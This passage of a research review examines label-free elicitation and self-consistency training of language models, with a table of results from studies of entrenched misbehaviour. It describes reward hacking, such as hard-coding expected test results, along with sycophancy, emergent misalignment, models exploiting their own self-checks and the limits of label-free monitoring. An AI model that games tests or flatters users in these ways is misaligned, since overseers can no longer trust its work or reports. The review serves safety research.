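Wen and colleagues also used a variant of the method to train a reward model from Claude 4 Sonnet, then used that reward model to train an assistant. A separate reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, scored this assistant about as highly on average as one trained with production-quality human labels. The label-free assistant did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding. An earlier blog post by the same group, *Unsupervised Elicitation* (2025), reported that with a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, the label-free assistant outperformed the human-supervised one.

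The results for the reward models themselves are less favourable. The Claude 4 Sonnet reward model trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average than the label-free version. On two difficult parts of the test, most reward models did little better than chance, but the one trained on those human labels reached 66%. So the human labels added something on the hard cases that the model couldn't supply.

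Wen and colleagues also built a task that their method could not solve, in which the better of two poems was the one that mentioned the sun. They did not tell the model this, and the model's labels were no better than guesses. The method finds only concepts that are already prominent in the model. It also needs the rule against contradictions. Without that rule, the search on Alpaca almost always gave every example the same label, much like answering 1 to every question, because identical labels are easy to predict from one another.

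Some of the gain has little to do with knowing the right answers. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that putting examples with random labels in the prompt closed 53% to 93% of the gap between prompting with no examples and prompting with many gold-labelled ones. Random labels don't show which answers are correct, so they must have helped mainly by showing the model what kind of task it faced.

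When Shrivastava and colleagues fine-tuned models on labels regenerated between updates, some runs collapsed to about 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes. Keeping the labels fixed prevented the collapse, as storing votes had for Shafayat and colleagues, but it clearly lowered accuracy in some settings.

None of these methods gives the model new information about the world. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats coherence as a form of regularization, a preference for behaviour that is already probable under the pretrained model. On this view, the whole training process is semi-supervised, with coherence supplementing labels rather than replacing them. He et al. likewise conclude that a reward based entirely on the model's internal state can't consistently push the model beyond its existing knowledge.

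A model can still reach new conclusions from old knowledge. If it finds a valid proof once in a thousand attempts, training could in principle make it find that proof every time. Training on the majority answer would make it find the proof less often, because an answer that rare almost never wins the vote.

### Whether agreement tracks truth on the hardest problems

Agreement is most useful where the model is usually right anyway. In Zhang and colleagues' test on financial questions, 93% of correct answers were highly consistent, but so were 60% of wrong ones. High consistency therefore multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by only about 1.5. If the same two rates held on problems the model gets right half the time, 61% of its consistent answers would be correct, compared with only 28% on problems it gets right one time in five.

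The rates could change on harder problems, but nothing in these data suggests they would improve. The share of errors that were highly consistent was about ten percentage points higher on the second-level exam for financial analysts than on the easier first-level one. Wrong answers that passed the consistency filter fell only from 7.2% of all answers at a threshold of 0.5 to 5.05% when the filter required complete agreement.

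A good method should be unsure about questions that have no definite answer. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this by mixing solutions to school mathematics problems with political value judgements. It covered prompting methods and probes, which are simple functions that read a truth score from a model's internal activations. Several methods separated correct solutions from incorrect ones well. But every method that worked without labels for the task was about as confident about the value judgements as about the mathematics. The researchers did not test the search algorithm by Wen and colleagues, but they included a prompting method that needs less computation and produces labels of similar accuracy.

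### Errors with a common cause

A model's labels can also be consistent because they follow something other than truth. Canavan and colleagues used public statements labeled for both factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked which statements were accurate, nearly all the methods' labels matched political leaning better than accuracy. In another experiment, a character in the prompt endorsed one of two solutions to a math problem. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 points, while extra punctuation changed it by less than five.

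Canavan and colleagues suggest that the methods pick up whatever feature is most prominent to the model. If so, the wrong labels have the same cause throughout the dataset. Errors with a shared cause add up in training instead of cancelling.

Rare events are another difficulty, and they matter for safety. The same researchers asked Llama models to rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones, after training on unlabelled sequences of which 99% or 100% were safe. They measured the chance that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing gives 0.5. With the 70-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers scored 0.87, and no other method exceeded 0.75. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the same probe scored only 0.67. Labels from an easy task can therefore help on a hard one, but not dependably. Combining several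 probes, or mixing labelled easy problems with unlabelled hard ones, only partly solved these problems.

### When the consistent behaviour is the bad one

Supervisors care about a model's conduct as well as its answers. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens to bad habits when a model trains to agree with itself. The two researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, used seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and fine-tuned copies of them to misbehave in one of four ways:

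- Reward hacking, in which the model cheats to get a high score, for example by hard-coding the results that a program's tests expect.
- Emergent misalignment, in which training on risky financial advice leads to harmful answers on other subjects.
- Spurious correlation, in which the model rates a restaurant review as positive because it mentions the ambiance.
- Sycophancy, in which the model confirms a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.

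Five of the seven training methods fine-tune the misbehaving model on its own responses. Self-confidence keeps the most probable of three responses. Diverse decoding generates three responses in different ways, and a separate ranking model chooses one. Multi-view keeps an answer only if it agrees with the model's answer in another format. Self-refinement has the model revise a draft, and self-rewarding has it put its own score in front of its response.

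The other two methods use pairs of prompts, one with a cue that triggers the misbehaviour and one without. They train the model to respond to the prompt with the cue as it would to the one without it, by matching either its output or its internal activations.

This is a single stage of fine-tuning without a reward that changes along the way, so the experiment doesn't test how long a training run can last. It tests whether agreement preserves behaviour that people don't want. The table shows the share of runs in which the misbehaviour decreased, with the average change in percentage points in brackets. It covers the models with up to 20 billion parameters:

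| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | 44% (−2.8) | 45% (0.0) | 28% (+2.2) | 12% (+4.2) |
| Diverse decoding | 80% (−27.7) | 38% (+0.2) | 61% (−3.9) | 42% (−1.7) |
| Multi-view | 44% (−2.0) | 74% (−1.4) | 36% (+2.5) | 20% (+4.2) |
| Self-refinement | 80% (−11.6) | 76% (−5.3) | 48% (+0.1) | 24% (+7.8) |
| Self-rewarding | 40% (−1.5) | 68% (−1.9) | 60% (−2.7) | 24% (+6.0) |
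| Matching outputs | 95% (−48.5) | 95% (−17.5) | 70% (−13.2) | 35% (+10.0) |
| Matching activations | 100% (−55.2) | 95% (−17.2) | 30% (+9.5) | 10% (+18.8) |
| Control: one greedy response | 70% (−7.1) | 80% (−0.8) | 40% (+1.2) | 30% (−0.7) |

Reward hacking and emergent misalignment mostly shrank, while sycophancy mostly grew. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to how consistent each behavior was. The sycophantic models praised and confirmed in nearly the same words every time, whereas reward hacking took many different forms. Earlier work found that the two matching methods reduce sycophancy, but it started from models that were not sycophantic, so their responses without the cue were good to copy.

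The effects varied widely between models. Under the five methods that train on the model's own responses, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and fell by 0.2 in the instruction-tuned version. The average rise over five models was only about four points, so the other three must have barely changed on average. At 70 billion parameters, with only one random seed per setting, reward hacking increased in all ten runs, by 23 points on average, and emergent misalignment decreased in all ten.

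The large reductions from the two matching methods may also reflect damage to the models. In one of the paper's tables, these models average 26% and 28% on MMLU, a four-option test on which guessing gives 25%, compared with about 52% for the other methods. A model that has lost most of its abilities would probably hack fewer rewards too. But the paper's breakdown by model doesn't match these averages, so the damage is only a suspicion.

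Africa and Mani also state that choosing the highest-scoring response increases misbehaviour if misbehaviour is more common among higher-scoring responses. Suppose half of a model's responses score high and 60% of those involve misbehaviour, compared with 40% of the low-scoring half. Choosing the highest-scoring of three responses then raises the rate of misbehaviour from 50% to 57.5%.

But measured misbehaviour usually varied by less than 10 points between low and high scores, too little to explain the largest changes. Training on a single response reduced reward hacking about as much as choosing among several. Africa and Mani conclude that retraining on the model's own output causes most of the reductions, while scoring and selection contribute to the growth in sycophancy. The second conclusion is weaker, because self-refinement and self-rewarding, which don't choose among several responses,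 raised sycophancy more than the methods that do.

The most surprising result concerns the source of the labels. For reward hacking in Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers replaced some of the model's own responses with those of another model and recorded the change in misbehaviour:

| Share replaced | Replacements from an 8B model | Replacements from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | −19.5% | −24.9% |
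| 25% | −27.8% | −11.7% |
| 50% | −39.0% | −2.4% |

Labels from the weaker model strengthened the reduction, and labels from the stronger one nearly removed it. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable labeller makes this kind of training safer. Africa and Mani suggest that the stronger model's responses may fit the trained model's own style less well, but they didn't test that explanation.

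The exact figures are doubtful. Both entries in the first row describe training without replacements, so the five-point difference between them must be noise. The paper's starting rate of 22.8% can't fall by 39 percentage points, so either the reported changes are relative or the starting rate is wrong. The weaker source is also described as the instruction-tuned 8B model in the main text but as the base model in the appendix.

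Training could make a model more compliant with harmful requests even when it reduced the targeted behaviour. Scores on StrongREJECT, which tests for such compliance, rose in 489 of 494 runs, from an average of 0.003 to 0.113. Africa and Mani did not test deliberate deception, which they expect to be a coherent behaviour. If deception is as stable as sycophancy, this kind of training could strengthen it.

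### Warning signs that need no labels

Early stopping normally depends on a labelled validation set, which doesn't exist for uncheckable problems. Developers could still watch for signs in the model's own outputs:

| Warning sign | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reward suddenly jumps | Drift towards a constant answer | Slow lock-in on wrong answers; a high reward also occurs in healthy runs |
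| KL divergence suddenly jumps | Drastic changes in what the model writes | Slow lock-in, one question at a time |
| One answer recurs across unrelated questions | A constant answer | Wrong answers that vary; an arbitrary rule that keeps the answers balanced |
| Answers stop changing between votes | The end of the period in which a correct answer can still win | Whether the settled answer is correct; questions that were wrong from the first vote |
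| Responses become very short or repetitive | Shortcuts under confidence rewards | Wrong answers with normal-looking reasoning |

A sudden jump in KL divergence is also easier to recognize than a high level, because the levels in He and colleagues' stable and collapsing runs differed by only a factor of about two.

All five signs would miss a plausible but wrong consensus. Suppose a model gives varied, well-argued answers, agrees with itself on nearly all of them, and is wrong on 30%. Each sign is calculated from the model's outputs alone, so it would have the same value if those outputs were all correct. A better calculation from the same outputs would have the same problem. To tell a true consensus from a false one, a supervisor needs outside evidence or a justified assumption about how correct answers differ from wrong ones.

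Canavan and colleagues call the result a silent failure. Their example is a label-free method for detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. Its developers might not learn that it was inadequate until it failed catastrophically.

Zhang and colleagues recommend labelling a sample of answers before relying on consistency in a new field, and counting the wrong answers that pass the filter. The sample can be small. If 5% of accepted answers are wrong, checking 59 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong answer. But the checker has to recognize a wrong answer, so when problems are beyond human ability, developers would have to rely on easier ones, as with early stopping.

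### A task the model can check for itself

Outside labels matter less when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. A study by He and colleagues tested this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Reaching 98 with 2, 4 and 25 means finding 25 × 4 − 2, but confirming that answer takes only two steps of arithmetic. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles. After each attempt, they prompted the model again to judge whether its solution was correct, and used that judgment as the reward.

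On 1,000 separate puzzles, both models reached higher accuracy with this reward than with sequence log-probability. Reward accuracy fell around step 200, which He and colleagues attribute to the model exploiting its own checks. It then recovered and settled above 0.5, while the gold-label reward kept rising. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. It learned with either of two versions of the checking prompt, while the base model learned with only one.

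He and colleagues call this reward external, although it comes from the model's own verdict. They argue that procedures for evaluating arithmetic, running code or validating formal proofs stay reliable however sophisticated the answers become. That is true of a separate program, but a model that checks its own work changes during training. Its verdicts also remained imperfect here, even on simple arithmetic.

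Formal proof checkers could reliably reward even proofs that no person can follow. Long-range forecasts and judgements about whether a plan is safe have no comparable check, so the Countdown result is little evidence of how well a model could supervise itself on them.
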